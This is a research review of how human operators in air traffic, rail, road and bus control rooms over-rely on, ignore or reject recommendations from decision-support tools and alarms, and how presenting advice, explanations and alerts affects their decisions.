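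Working controllers also shift their attention when a tool offers more help. In the American simulation study *Decision support automation research in the en route air traffic control environment*, 16 certified controllers handled two levels of traffic using paper flight strips, electronic strips that indicated conflicts, or a tool that predicted conflicts and let them try out a change before making it. Each controller worked either as the radar controller, who talks to the pilots, or as the data controller, who helps to plan ahead. With more automation, data controllers looked less at the radar display and more at the tool. Controllers also had a higher workload and poorer situation awareness, which is their grasp of the traffic and what it will do next.

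Looking at the tool can be reasonable, since it displays information about conflicts that the radar display may not. Where the expert observers noticed a difference in performance, they judged it better with more automation. The controllers may therefore have worked better while knowing less about the traffic. That could be harmless until the tool misses a conflict and the controller needs the knowledge she has lost. When traffic was heavier, the controllers shifted their attention back to the radar.

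Checking can also delay trains. Suppose that at a junction the tool recommends the wrong train order one time in fifty, and each wrong order causes ten minutes of delay. A check that catches every error saves an average of 12 seconds, so if it makes another train wait for 30 seconds, the signaller is better off not checking. But during engineering work, when one recommendation in five is wrong, the same check saves an average of two minutes and is worth making.

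A signaller can change her habits in time only if she knows that the tool's error rate has risen. If its recommendations look the same as before, she can learn this only from her own checks, from the delays that follow or from somebody who tells her. Once she stops checking, she has to rely on the other two. Delays are a poor substitute for checks because they have many causes, and by the time she notices a pattern, she may have accepted several bad recommendations.

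### When accepting is quicker than checking

Woroch, Zingale and Masalonis (2017), in *Traffic Flow Management Tools*, tested how workload and the quality of advice combine. Their 16 volunteers, from the Federal Aviation Administration's technical centre, had never used flow management tools. In each scenario, a volunteer had four minutes to reroute five flights after storms closed their planned route. Each flight had six remaining routes, each scored on weather, congestion and delay.

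In most scenarios a tool recommended either one route or three. The experimenters had chosen the recommendations in advance to control their quality. When the tool was reliable, its single recommendation was the best route for four of the five flights and the second best for the other. When it was unreliable, it recommended the second- or third-best route every time.

The details of a recommended route appeared automatically, but to see any other route the volunteer had to select it and wait three seconds. With a single recommendation, looking at the five alternatives for each of the five flights meant 75 seconds of waiting, almost a third of the available time. The volunteers also had to respond to messages and report on sectors that turned red. They had eight of these extra tasks in the low-workload scenarios and 20 in the high-workload scenarios, or one every 12 seconds on average.

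Scores fell when workload rose and when the advice was less reliable, and unreliable advice lowered scores less when workload was low. Woroch and colleagues infer that volunteers with time to spare looked at other routes and found better ones, while busy volunteers had to accept the tool's recommendation. The differences were modest, with average scores for every combination of workload and reliability between 3,950 and 4,300 points out of a nominal 5,000.

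The results suggest over-reliance but do not measure it directly, because Woroch and colleagues report route scores and questionnaire ratings, not how often the volunteers accepted a poor recommendation. Some volunteers may have knowingly taken a second-best route to save time, which would have been reasonable. Choosing a second-best route around a storm is also a much milder error than turning towards another aircraft.

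The volunteers' accounts are also hard to interpret. At the end of the experiment, they rated their likelihood of using a suggested route at 6.63 out of 10 when they were busy and 4.75 when they were not. But the reliance ratings they gave after each flight hardly differed, averaging 5.16 under high workload and 5.14 under low workload. Woroch and colleagues describe this second difference as an increase in reliance, and it was statistically significant, but 0.02 of a point is far too small to explain the lower scores. People may remember relying on a tool more than they reported at the time, so a manager should be wary of using interviews alone to judge whether a busy shift relies on its tool too much.

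An operator who cannot check a recommendation may be right to accept it, even from a tool that is often wrong. Woroch and colleagues cite a 2002 laboratory study by Wiegmann in which some people agreed with a tool about as often as they believed it was right. If a tool is right 80 per cent of the time and the operator cannot tell which recommendations are wrong, always agreeing gives 80 per cent correct decisions. Agreeing with a random 80 per cent of recommendations does worse, giving 68 per cent (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) if there are only two options.

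An operator who always agrees will accept a wrong recommendation one time in five. Urging her to be more critical would only make her reject good advice along with bad, so she needs a way to tell them apart. Woroch and colleagues gave half their volunteers three extra training slides and a reference card for this purpose. The tool used one of two methods, and the slides explained which worked well for eastbound flights and which for westbound flights. The volunteers who had this knowledge did better than the others only when the workload was high, presumably because they knew when they could accept a recommendation without looking further.

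These results come from 16 novice volunteers, six of whom worked in the technical centre's human factors laboratory. Each spent about two and a half hours on the experiment. Woroch and colleagues expect experienced flow managers to behave differently, because they have solutions that have worked before and may ignore advice that differs from those solutions. Flow managers could therefore be more likely than the volunteers to reject a recommended route, whether it is good or bad.

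### How a first proposal narrows the search

Even with enough time, an operator may consider fewer options once a tool has proposed one. Suppose an express and a local train both need platform 2. Without a tool, a dispatcher might think of holding the local, holding the express or sending one of them to platform 5. If a tool recommends holding the local, she may ask only whether that would be acceptable. She confirms that the signal is in a suitable place and that the delay is small, and she accepts. She has checked the recommendation properly, but she has never thought about platform 5, which would have avoided any delay.

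When the tool in the flow management experiment was unreliable, volunteers did not do significantly better with three recommendations than with one, although Woroch and colleagues say in their summary that three worked better. The experimenters had left the best route out of all the unreliable recommendations, including the sets of three, so even a volunteer who chose carefully among the three would have missed it. A longer list helps only if it contains the right answer or prompts people to look beyond it. When the tool was reliable, volunteers scored higher with one recommendation than with three.

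The narrowing is probably worse when the operator could not have found a good answer alone. Zhang's doctoral thesis, *Using Imperfect AI to Support High-Stakes Decisions* (2025), reports experiments in which lay people made simple decisions with help from AI. They were especially likely to accept wrong recommendations when the decisions were difficult and after using the AI repeatedly, and common kinds of explanation did not effectively prevent this. The title of one paper in the thesis, "You can only verify when you know the answer", suggests a reason.

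A dispatcher can see at once that a train is too long for the recommended platform. But if the tool recommends a new order for twelve trains after a signal failure, she may have to do much of the rescheduling herself before she can judge the recommendation. She is therefore least able to check the tool on hard problems like this, which are the ones she most needs it for.

Zhang's participants were not controllers, and experience changes which decisions are difficult. A signaller who has run the same junction for ten years may find it easy to decide the order of trains there, while a recruit does not. The effect of repeated use is even harder to infer from a laboratory study, because sessions are short and an operator may use a tool for years. She might grow more careless, or she might see enough mistakes to learn where the tool is weak, depending partly on whether she finds out when a recommendation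 was wrong.

### When several people could have checked

Operators may also check less because they believe somebody else has already checked. A signaller knows that engineers tested the tool, her managers approved it and a colleague can see the same screen. In an air traffic team, the radar controller may assume that the data controller is looking for conflicts, while the data controller is waiting for the tool to flag one.

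Checking only when a tool gives an alert can remove most of the benefit of having a second check. Suppose a tool misses one conflict in 20 and a controller working independently misses one in ten. If their misses are unrelated, both will overlook only one conflict in 200. If the controller looks only when the tool gives an alert, nobody is searching for the conflicts it misses, and the team will overlook one in 20. A safety case that multiplies the two rates would then understate the risk by a factor of ten.

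None of the experiments described here varied who would be held responsible for a mistake, so they do not show how strongly a sense of shared responsibility affects operators. The effect might even be the reverse of what is expected. A signaller who expects to be blamed for a delay may check more carefully, or she may follow the tool because a decision the software recommended is easier to defend. An employer can influence which she does by how it treats people who overrule the tool and turn out to be wrong.

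### Whether automation bias is just too much trust

Excessive trust in their tools does not fully explain why operators follow wrong recommendations. If it did, the operators with the most trust would accept the most wrong recommendations, and making operators more sceptical would solve the problem.

The volunteers in the flow management experiment do not fit that account. Those who had learned when the tool worked well rated its performance higher than the others did (7.13 out of 10 compared with 5.00). They also reported more trust in it (6.25 compared with 4.88), although with so few people this difference was not statistically significant. Yet they said they relied on the tool much more when it was reliable than when it was not, while the other volunteers reported about the same reliance in both cases. Trying to reduce trust might have made the better-informed group worse.

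*Trust in the Automatic Train Supervision System* (2025), a survey of experienced subway dispatchers in five Chinese cities, also suggests that trust is only part of the explanation. It analysed 160 valid questionnaires from dispatchers, who use the system to monitor and control trains. Dispatchers who trusted the system more reported relying on it more during routine monitoring. Trust did not directly predict how much they relied on it in emergencies (the coefficient was −0.049, where zero means no association), but routine reliance did. The researchers suggest that everyday use teaches dispatchers how reliable the system is, but the same pattern could arise if people under pressure fall back on what they normally do.

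The dispatchers reported their own behaviour, in a room supervised by duty managers, and nobody recorded what they did in an emergency. The questionnaire also did not separate relying on the system when it was right from relying on it when it was wrong, so it does not measure over-reliance. It still gives some reason to doubt that trust drives behaviour in an emergency.

Other evidence fits the trust explanation better. In the simulation with 16 certified controllers, controllers trusted the automation more when they had more of it and less when traffic was heavier. Data controllers also looked more at the tool when they had more automation and more at the radar when traffic increased. These results are consistent with controllers watching the traffic more closely because they trusted the tool less. But heavier traffic also gives controllers more aircraft to watch, which could make them look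 at the radar more regardless of how much they trusted the tool.

Trust probably matters most when an operator has the time and knowledge to check a recommendation but decides not to. An investigator should therefore find out what information the operator had, and how much time she had to use it, before concluding that she accepted a wrong recommendation because she trusted the tool too much.

### Bad Aibling, and the gap in road and transit evidence

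Over-reliance easily becomes an explanation after an accident. For example, two trains collided head-on near Bad Aibling, Bavaria, in February 2016. *Trust in the Automatic Train Supervision System* attributes the collision to the dispatcher's error and to over-reliance on the signalling system's safety redundancy, and uses it as a warning against excessive trust in automation.

Attributing the accident to over-reliance on signalling safeguards would require evidence that the dispatcher skipped a check because he expected the signalling to keep the trains apart. Such evidence might include what his display showed, what he said he expected, and whether he had skipped the same check on other days. A dispatcher who was distracted, or who misread where two trains were due to pass, could make the same error without relying on the safeguards, and one who deliberately overrode a safeguard would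 not have been relying on it. The survey's account of the accident includes none of this evidence, so it does not establish that over-reliance was a cause. Unlike decision support tools, signalling safeguards block unsafe movements and do not recommend actions, so even a proven case of over-reliance on them would do little to explain why dispatchers accept bad advice.

Experiments on road and public transport control would be more useful than accident stories, but they seem to be scarce. *Designing the Interaction With Intelligent Decision Support Systems in Control Rooms* (Mancuso, Tancredi and Presta, 2025) covers 25 studies from 2015 to 2025 on situation awareness, trust or explanations. Two concerned railways, one concerned air traffic control, and none is listed under road traffic, bus or metro control. The search required terms for both control rooms and artificial intelligence, so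 it would have missed experiments that used other words, as many in air traffic control do.

Road operators may be especially prone to complacency, which seems to arise when several tasks compete for attention. During an incident, they watch cameras, speak to the police and change signs. Experience also does little to help them spot a tool's mistakes, because even a sound diversion plan can fail when drivers ignore it. Operators could therefore keep trusting a tool that has given poor advice for months.

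Bus controllers may learn more from a hold that is too long than from one their tool fails to recommend. If the tool holds a bus for too long, the controller can see the gap behind it shrink within a few minutes and release it. If the tool misses a needed hold, two buses may gradually bunch together several stops later, and heavy traffic or a slow driver could equally be the cause. Controllers might therefore correct their view of the tool's recommendations but remain unaware of how often it misses a needed hold.

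## How operators come to reject or ignore sound recommendations

When a bus controller rejects a sound recommendation to hold a bus, the worst result is usually a longer wait for passengers further along the route. Ignoring a tool matters more when its purpose is to catch mistakes. An air traffic controller who habitually dismisses a tool's alerts misses as many conflicts as she would without it, but the safety case still counts her and the tool as two separate checks.

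Under-reliance is harder to notice than over-reliance. If an operator accepts a wrong recommendation, the result may be a near miss or a long delay, and somebody investigates. If a signaller overrules good advice, the trains usually still arrive, perhaps a few minutes later than they could have. Nobody sees what the tool's choice would have achieved, so the signaller has little chance to learn that she was wrong.

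### Why most alarms about rare events are false

Software that detects road incidents checks each stretch of road repeatedly, and almost every check finds ordinary traffic. If 10,000 checks include two real incidents and the software detects 95 per cent of incidents, it raises 1.9 true alarms on average. If it also gives a false alarm on 1 per cent of the other 9,998 checks, it raises about 100 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 54 is genuine.

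A system that checks 50 stretches of road once a minute makes 10,000 checks in three hours and 20 minutes. The operator gets a false alarm every two minutes and a true alarm about every hour and 45 minutes.

Better detection would hardly help her, because even if the software caught every incident, only two alarms in 102 would be genuine. For half the alarms to be genuine, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1 per cent to about 0.02 per cent. Developers can get closer to this by having the software wait for two positive checks in a row before it raises an alarm. If errors on successive checks were unrelated, there would be about one false alarm for every 1.8 true ones, and each alarm would arrive a minute later. In practice, a detector that misreads the traffic at 8:00 will often misread it again at 8:01, so the second check would remove fewer false alarms than this.

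The false-alarm rate a supplier quotes can mislead a buyer. The World Road Association (PIARC) explains in *Automatic Incident Detection (AID)* that the usual measure divides false alarms by all the checks the system makes. In PIARC's example, that rate is 1 per cent, although 98 per cent of the alarms are false. PIARC says incident-detection algorithms have had mixed success since the 1970s, mainly because of false alarms.

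Many road traffic centres do not use incident detection algorithms. To study why, Williams and Guin (2007), in *Traffic Management Center Use of Incident Detection Algorithms*, surveyed people across the United States who make or influence that decision. A later review by Caltrans, California's transport department, cites research attributing limited use in American centres to high false-alarm rates and the difficulty of calibration. It also cites a 2008 paper reporting that few centres in England had adopted the systems and that false alerts had added unnecessarily to operators' workload.

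This evidence covers whether centres use the software, but not how often operators ignored true alarms. Some centres may have been right not to use it. Suppose an operator needs 30 seconds to check each alarm on camera. Checking the 100 false alarms then takes 50 minutes of her three hours and 20 minutes. If drivers phone in each incident three minutes after the software detects it, she gains less than six minutes' warning in total. That is probably not worth the time on an open road, but three minutes' warning of a tunnel fire could save lives.

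Software can also filter alarms before the operator sees them. *Detection technology testbed on I-475*, a Georgia Department of Transportation project that ended in 2020, proposed using machine learning to remove most of the noncritical alarms from video detection and attach a confidence value to the rest. Such a filter risks removing an alarm that matters.

### The alarms before the Fort Totten collision

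On 22 June 2009, a Washington Metro train ran into the back of a stopped train near Fort Totten station, killing nine people. In *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains Near Fort Totten Station* (2010), the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, traced the collision to a faulty track circuit. A track circuit detects a train when the train interrupts an electrical signal sent through a section of rail. This one had missed almost every train for five days. When a train stopped entirely within the section, the automatic control system treated the track as empty and sent the next train towards the stopped train.

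Software in the control centre used fixed rules to spot circuits that were behaving oddly. Each week it raised about 5,000 alarms for circuits that appeared occupied when no train was there, and about 3,000 for circuits that appeared empty when a train should have been there. This averaged one alarm every 76 seconds. About 100 of the system's 3,000 circuits produced most of the alarms. Metro had classified these alarms as minor. The software acknowledged and deleted any minor alarm that nobody acknowledged within 60 seconds, so a controller could miss one by taking a telephone call.

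The software also removed a train from the display, without raising an alarm, when every sign of it had disappeared for 30 seconds. It did this because faulty circuits created more than 1,000 "ghost" trains a week. A real train standing on a circuit that could not detect it would be removed in the same way.

The NTSB investigator Ruben Payan said that the alarms were "being ignored because of the large amount that were being reported", according to Tyson (2010) in the *Washington Post*. But the board concluded that the software's design and the number of routine alarms made it unreasonable to expect controllers to foresee the collision or warn either driver, according to its findings as reposted in the railway forum thread *ntsb hearing on ft totten*.

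Many of the alarms reported real malfunctions, but most gave a controller nothing useful to do. They could have been more useful to maintenance staff, who had five days to find the fault. A train that disappears from one circuit and reappears on the next meets the software's conditions for an alarm, so the faulty circuit had probably been producing alarms throughout those five days. A daily count of alarms for each circuit might have revealed the sudden change, which a controller watching alarms appear and disappear had little chance of noticing.

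### Conflict alerts that controllers did not ignore

Frequent false alarms do not always lead operators to ignore true ones. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, looked for a "cry wolf" effect among working controllers at five air traffic facilities. They examined radar records around 497 alerts, each warning that two aircraft were about to get too close. For each alert, they checked whether it was true, whether and how quickly an aircraft then changed course or height, and whether the aircraft got too close.

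Overall, 47 per cent of the alerts were false. Controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no more likely to miss true ones or respond late, and aircraft there were no more likely to lose separation. Controllers often acted before the alert appeared.

This last finding suggests that controllers were detecting conflicts themselves. If so, they would have responded to many of the real conflicts even if they had ignored the alerts. The result is therefore better evidence that false alerts did no harm at these facilities than that controllers heeded the true ones. A comparison of only five facilities could also miss a modest effect.

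Even so, there are good reasons to expect a weaker cry-wolf effect here than on the roads. More than half the alerts were true, compared with one in 54 in the road example. The controller can also judge an alert by looking at two aircraft already on her screen, whereas a road operator may have to find the right camera first. Rovira and Parasuraman's experiment also supports this expectation, because certified controllers benefited from a conflict aid even though one in four of its alerts was false.

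Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62 per cent of en-route conflict alerts and 91 per cent of en-route low-altitude warnings in air traffic control were nuisances. They based the estimate partly on whether and when controllers responded, so it may count as nuisances some sound alerts that controllers wrongly ignored.

In a more extreme case, a system in West African upper airspace produced 315 conflict alerts in 11 months, and experts classified 313 of them as false, according to *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024). A controller who dismissed every alert would have been right more than 99 per cent of the time, but would have dismissed both genuine ones. The researchers warn that so many false alerts could produce a cry-wolf effect, particularly when they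 sound the same as other alarms.

### When signallers cannot predict the software

Automatic Route Setting (ARS) does not show its choices in advance, so a signaller who fears a bad one has to act before she knows what ARS would choose. Suppose it chooses correctly at a junction 95 per cent of the time, and a wrong choice delays a train by ten minutes. Leaving ARS alone then causes an average delay of 30 seconds, while setting the route by hand takes her eight seconds. If she has the time, it makes sense for her to set it by hand every time, even though 19 out of 20 of her interventions are unnecessary. If ARS displayed its choice early enough, she would need to intervene only one time in 20.

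Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), in *Understanding Is Key*, studied how often signallers intervene during real work. They made 24 observations of 21 signallers in four British signalling centres. All the signallers were men with at least five years' experience with ARS. Each observation ran from 4.30 to 6 p.m., and every five seconds a researcher recorded whether the signaller was monitoring, intervening, planning, communicating or doing something unrelated to signalling. The signallers also rated their agreement with 19 statements about ARS, such as "I understand how ARS works".

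The signallers spent an average of 9 per cent of the time intervening, ranging from 1 to 19 per cent. Since a typical intervention took about eight seconds, the average signaller intervened roughly 60 times, or once every minute and a half. They spent another 48 per cent of the time purely monitoring. One signaller chose not to use ARS at all.

The researchers then compared signallers who had worked at the same workstation, where the traffic should have been nearly identical. Those who intervened least reported a better understanding of how ARS works and why it makes its decisions. They also trusted it more and were more likely to say that it gave explicit information about its intentions. Those who intervened most were more likely to call it very unpredictable. Trust did not differ significantly between signallers who monitored a lot and those who monitored little.

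Balfe and colleagues suggest that in real control rooms, understanding and feedback may matter more than reliability or competence. But the link between understanding and intervention could also run the other way. A signaller who leaves ARS alone sees more of its decisions and may understand it better as a result. One who has just spent fifteen minutes overruling it may call it unpredictable to justify what he did. Researchers could test whether understanding reduces intervention by explaining ARS's decisions to a randomly chosen half of a group of signallers and checking whether that half then intervened less.

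The comparison also used only 19 signallers, with eight in the low-intervention group and five in the high-intervention group. If the researchers tested all 19 statements against monitoring, intervention and time spent on other things, they made 57 comparisons, and about three would be statistically significant by chance. They found nine, all in the direction they expected, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

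The researchers attribute the variation in intervention mainly to differences between individuals. But they observed one signaller at the same workstation on two days when it was reportedly running smoothly, and he intervened much more on one day than the other, so something other than his general opinion of ARS must have changed.

The study also does not show that the interventions were mistakes. Balfe and colleagues describe them as disuse, but nobody checked whether ARS would have made a better choice. The signallers all agreed that ARS performs well in normal conditions, but they strongly criticised its performance during disruption, so some may have intervened where they knew it was weak. Testing whether the interventions helped would require replaying the same traffic in a simulator, with and without each one, and comparing the delays.

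### Advice that arrives too late

An operator may also reject a good recommendation because she has already acted. Suppose a dispatcher learns at 14:00 that a train has broken down. She decides to turn the next train back one station early and phones its driver and the station staff. At 14:03, a tool recommends rerouting that train onto another line, which would have saved four minutes. By then, passengers are getting off, and changing the plan would take two more calls and a new announcement. She is right to carry on, but the log records only that she rejected the recommendation.

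Designers trying to reduce false alarms can lead operators to ignore accurate ones. If incident-detection software waits an extra minute to confirm each incident, drivers may report it by phone first. The remaining alarms are more likely to be true, but they seldom give the operator new information, so she has little reason to watch for them.

### Bus-holding instructions in Boston and Chicago

In bus operations, a recommendation often passes through a supervisor, who gives the instruction, and a driver, who carries it out, and either can reject it. In Boston in 1987, supervisors had instructions to hold buses at a control point until the gap to the bus ahead reached a set minimum. Abkowitz and Lepofsky report in *Implementing headway-based reliability control on transit routes* (1990) that the supervisors did not follow these instructions consistently, which hampered the evaluation.

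*Deploying Robust Decision Support Systems for Transit Headway Control* (Rodriguez, Koutsopoulos and Zhao, 2025) measured what drivers did in two Chicago trials. A machine-learning tool recommended how long to hold each bus. A supervisor passed the instruction to the driver and confirmed it in an app.

| | Route 81 | Route 66 |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | 17–21 October 2022 | 6–17 November 2023 |
| Where supervisors held buses | At the terminal | At stops along the route |
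| Recorded instructions | 80 | 174 |
| Instructions drivers followed | 28 (35%) | 99 (57%) |
| Change in average passenger wait | −8.7% in the morning, −19.9% in the afternoon | −5.8% |

Rodriguez and colleagues attribute the higher compliance on Route 66 to supervisors who enforced the hold at the stops. However, they measured compliance differently on the two routes. On Route 81, a driver counted as complying if the bus left within 45 seconds of the instructed time. On Route 66, the bus had to stand longer than 90 per cent of buses given no instruction, after allowing for boarding and alighting. About one in ten uninstructed buses would also meet that standard, so the 57 per cent counted as complying probably includes some that would have waited anyway.

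On Route 81, drivers were less likely to comply the further the instructed departure time was from the timetable. When supervisors asked for a departure three to five minutes early, every driver who failed to comply left later than instructed, and so closer to the scheduled time. The transit agency had told drivers that it would not enforce punctuality during the trial, but years of working to a timetable may have influenced them more. Some drivers also thought that leaving late would shorten their break at the end of the trip. Drivers could therefore have a reason to refuse an instruction even if they believed that the tool had calculated the gaps correctly.

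Drivers also know about street conditions that the tool may not account for. Some of the stops on Route 66 were just before traffic lights, so a driver who waited for the full hold could get stuck at a red light. Rodriguez and colleagues add that a driver might refuse to hold a bus where it would block other traffic. The remedy in such cases may be to choose a different stop rather than to give drivers more training. After trials on three other routes, Berrebi, Watkins and Laval concluded in *From Research to Practice* that drivers are best placed to make the final decision and should receive holding instructions directly.

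Waits fell even though drivers ignored many of the instructions. Rodriguez and colleagues cite a 2015 simulation in which holding achieved 88 per cent of its maximum benefit when each bus had a 50 per cent chance of complying. The benefit fell substantially when the same buses refused every time. Occasional refusals by many drivers may therefore do less harm than constant refusal by a few, and an average compliance rate does not distinguish between the two patterns.

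The tool may not account for all of the improvements in Chicago. The researchers compared each trial with the two weeks before it, and the agency assigned extra supervisors to both trials. The Route 81 afternoons, which improved most, also had 6 per cent more trips than before.

The compliance figures describe drivers and give little evidence of whether supervisors relied on the tool, because the app recorded an instruction only when a supervisor confirmed it. On Route 81, 78 of the 158 trips had no recorded adjustment, and Rodriguez and colleagues do not report how many of those had a recommendation that the supervisor chose not to pass on. An agency testing a similar tool should record every recommendation, including those the supervisor does not pass on.

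### Confidence in one's own skill

Experienced people may reject advice because they think they can do better. In both Chicago trials, drivers who did not comply tended to be more senior than those who did. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that senior drivers may be more confident of recovering from delays on their own. They also warn of selection bias, because junior drivers may be more affected by disruption and so receive more instructions. They cite a 2024 survey in which more confident drivers said they were less willing to comply.

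Most signallers in the 2018 study also thought ARS was less competent than they were. But those who intervened most did not rate its competence significantly lower than those who intervened least did, so this belief alone does not explain why some intervened more than others. Air traffic controllers have sometimes rejected their own past solutions when a tool appeared to recommend them, so confidence in their own methods cannot fully explain their rejections either.

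An operator can be less accurate than a tool overall and still be right to overrule it sometimes. Suppose a signaller and a tool each choose between two train orders 100 times. The tool is right 95 times and she is right 90 times. They disagree 11 times, and the tool is right in eight of those cases. In the other three, she is right, and each involves a phone call from a driver that the tool has no record of. If she overrules the tool only in those three cases, she gets 98 right instead of the 95 she would get by always accepting its recommendation.

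## Designing how a recommendation is presented

To overrule a tool only when it is wrong, a signaller has to spot its mistakes in time, and the way it presents its advice can help or hinder her. Designers can choose how many options to show, when to show them, and whether to add reasons or a measure of uncertainty. They can also adapt the advice to the way she works, or give her information and leave the decision to her.

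Most experiments on these choices measured whether people accepted or liked the advice, not whether they made better decisions. Suppose a tool gives 90 sound recommendations and 10 wrong ones. With the old screen, a dispatcher accepts 80 of the sound ones and 3 of the wrong ones. With a new screen, she accepts 85 and 9. Her acceptance rate rises from 83 per cent to 94, but her correct responses (accepting sound advice or rejecting wrong advice) fall from 87 to 86.

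### One recommendation or several

Showing several options should reduce over-reliance, because the operator has to compare them before choosing. But it also gives the operator more ways to make a mistake. In the flow management experiment described earlier, volunteers using a reliable tool scored higher when it recommended one route than when it recommended three.

For example, suppose a tool's first choice is the best option 80 per cent of the time, and its top three choices include the best option 95 per cent of the time. An operator who always accepts the first choice is right 80 per cent of the time. To do as well, an operator choosing from the three must pick the best option in about 84 per cent of the cases where it is among them.

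A list of options is most useful when the operator has information the tool lacks and the options differ enough for that information to matter. For example, a dispatcher has hardly any choice if the plans hold the local train for three, four or five minutes, but she has a real one if she can hold the local, hold the express or send one of them to another platform. The list should also show what will happen if she does nothing.

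Another approach is to show one recommendation and make it easy to alter. MAHALO, a European research project, built a machine-learning tool that recommended turns to air traffic controllers. They could accept a turn, adjust it by a few degrees, reverse its direction or change the aircraft's altitude instead. Controllers generally liked this flexibility, according to the project's design guidelines in *Learning for Air Traffic Management* (Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues, 2023). Cocchioni and colleagues consider the flexibility worthwhile even though controllers will sometimes make an optimal recommendation slightly worse, but the project did not measure whether the benefits outweigh this drawback.

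### Before or after the operator forms a plan

Cocchioni and colleagues advise giving a recommendation before the operator decides what to do. Early advice can save her the work of making a plan, and she has no plan of her own to give up. But if the advice is wrong, she has to judge it without an independent view of the problem.

Designers who want a controller to form her own view first can make her commit to an answer before the tool reveals its own, or delay the recommendation. Researchers call such measures *cognitive forcing*. *Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024) reviews earlier experiments and reports that cognitive forcing works but people dislike it. It also leaves people without help while they work out their answer. Almost all the experiments in that part of the review used simple, artificial tasks and lay participants.

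In a control room, whether operators should form their own answer before seeing the recommendation may depend on how much time they have. A supervisor planning tomorrow's sectors can write down her own split before she looks at the tool's. A controller with two jets four minutes apart could use up most of her margin making a plan and comparing it with the tool's. In the road-object test described earlier, people had at most ten seconds and made more errors when they answered first. Prompting for an answer can also become a formality, because dispatchers may type anything to unlock the recommendation.

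A compromise is to show the facts early and the recommendation later. For the junction, a tool could show at 09:50 that the express and the local will need the same track. At 09:56, or sooner if the dispatcher asked, it would recommend which train should go first. She would have six minutes to form her own view, and would still get the recommendation if she was too busy to form one. None of the experiments described here tested this arrangement.

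### With or without reasons

An explanation should help an operator tell sound advice from wrong advice. If the screen reads "express first, because it will reach the junction at 10:04", a dispatcher who has just heard that the train is running later can reject the advice. An explanation backfires when it only makes the advice more convincing. Zhang and colleagues report mixed results from earlier experiments, in which explanations often led people, including some experts, to trust a tool blindly.

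**ARTIMATION's three displays.** ARTIMATION, another European project, tested explanations for an optimising tool that recommends turns to separate aircraft. The tool used a *genetic algorithm*, which generates many sets of flight paths, then repeatedly alters and recombines the better ones. It scored each set on how long aircraft would be in conflict, how far they would fly and how many turns they would make. Hurter, Degas and colleagues, in *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control*, compared three displays:

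- The *black box* showed only the recommended paths, the instructions to give and the smallest distance between aircraft.
- The *heat map* added green areas where each aircraft could safely fly and red areas where it would come into conflict.
- The *storyboard* showed the solution step by step, with a less efficient alternative and the solution that would still work if the controller waited.

The 21 participants were 11 experts, mostly instructors and former controllers, and 10 students close to finishing their training. (The paper's abstract reverses the two numbers.) For each conflict, the participants watched 45 seconds of traffic, studied the recommendation for up to a minute and drew the solution they would use.

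All 11 experts preferred the black box, mainly because it was easy to understand and let them decide faster. Participants overall also rated it more acceptable than the heat map or the storyboard. Of the ten students, six said they would like to use the black box in future, three chose the heat map and one chose the storyboard.

This is weak evidence against explanations in general, because the heat map and storyboard were also less familiar and more cluttered than the black box. Participants warned that the heat map could hide important information on the radar. A short reason in words might have been more popular. Most participants also thought the tool unnecessary for conflicts between two aircraft, which they could easily solve themselves.

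The participants often compared the recommendation with their own plan. When the two differed, some began to doubt their plan, and students reported this more often than experts. Doubt is useful if the operator's plan is worse, but it takes time. One controller also feared being unable to recover quickly if somebody else's solution went wrong.

*Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control* (Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues, 2025) is a second analysis of the same experiment, using the same 21 participants. It compared only the black box and the heat map, and this time the heat map did better. Recordings of brain activity indicated a lower workload with the heat map, and participants appeared more willing to use the tool.

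The second finding contradicts the earlier paper. Both teams combined participants' ratings of whether they wanted to keep using the tool and whether they liked its interface. Hurter and colleagues found that the black box scored significantly higher on this combined measure, while Cartocci and colleagues found that the heat map did. The later paper does not explain the reversal, so neither result is a safe basis for choosing a display.

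The lower workload is also hard to interpret. Participants may have needed less effort because the heat map was clearer, or because they checked less. Cartocci and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure speed, accuracy or errors, so their results don't show which display led to better decisions.

**Reduced checking by pilots.** *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement*, by Sadler, Battiste and colleagues, reports a NASA experiment that measured both what pilots did and what they thought. Twelve airline pilots acted as ground dispatchers finding new destinations for aircraft. Each worked under time pressure through six scenarios of six aircraft each. An algorithm estimated the risk of landing on each runway within 200 nautical miles and recommended the best one.

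The simplest display showed the airport, runway, approach and distance. The middle one added the chance of landing on the first attempt. The fullest also showed the reasons behind that estimate, such as conditions on the way or at the runway.

Pilots trusted the tool more and followed more of its recommendations when the display showed more information. They were also less likely to open the weather broadcasts and approach charts the advice was based on, or to look into other airports. Sadler and colleagues conclude that transparency helps people rely on automation.

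But the recommendation was always the best option by the algorithm's own measure, so the pilots lost nothing on that measure by checking less. If the algorithm had used an out-of-date weather report, its reasons would have come from the same report, and a pilot who read them instead of the current broadcast would have missed the error. The experiment shows that explanations can replace checking, but not how much harm this does when the advice is wrong.

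In *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?*, Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues (2025) interviewed eight licensed air traffic controllers from four countries. The researchers described an imaginary tool that detects a conflict between two aircraft in a busy sector and recommends turning one and changing the other's altitude. They then asked the controllers about each of 11 purposes an explanation might serve.

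All eight controllers wanted explanations of the tool's advice for writing reports. Seven did not want an explanation when the advice matched their own plan, and only four clearly wanted one when they disagreed with the advice. Five did not want one when they doubted the tool, and one of those five said that somebody who distrusts a tool will also distrust its explanations.

The controllers ranked safety as the most important of the 11 purposes and report-writing among the least important, although the differences in ranking were not statistically significant. They also wanted to know why advice was safe and why the tool favoured one aircraft over another. These responses weigh against keeping explanations in the records and off the screen, which their earlier answers could suggest. However, the controllers had no real tool or traffic in front of them, so they could only predict what they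 would need.

Two controllers remarked that AI could write an explanation for the record "in a way that protects me". An investigator would learn very little from such an explanation about what the controller had checked.

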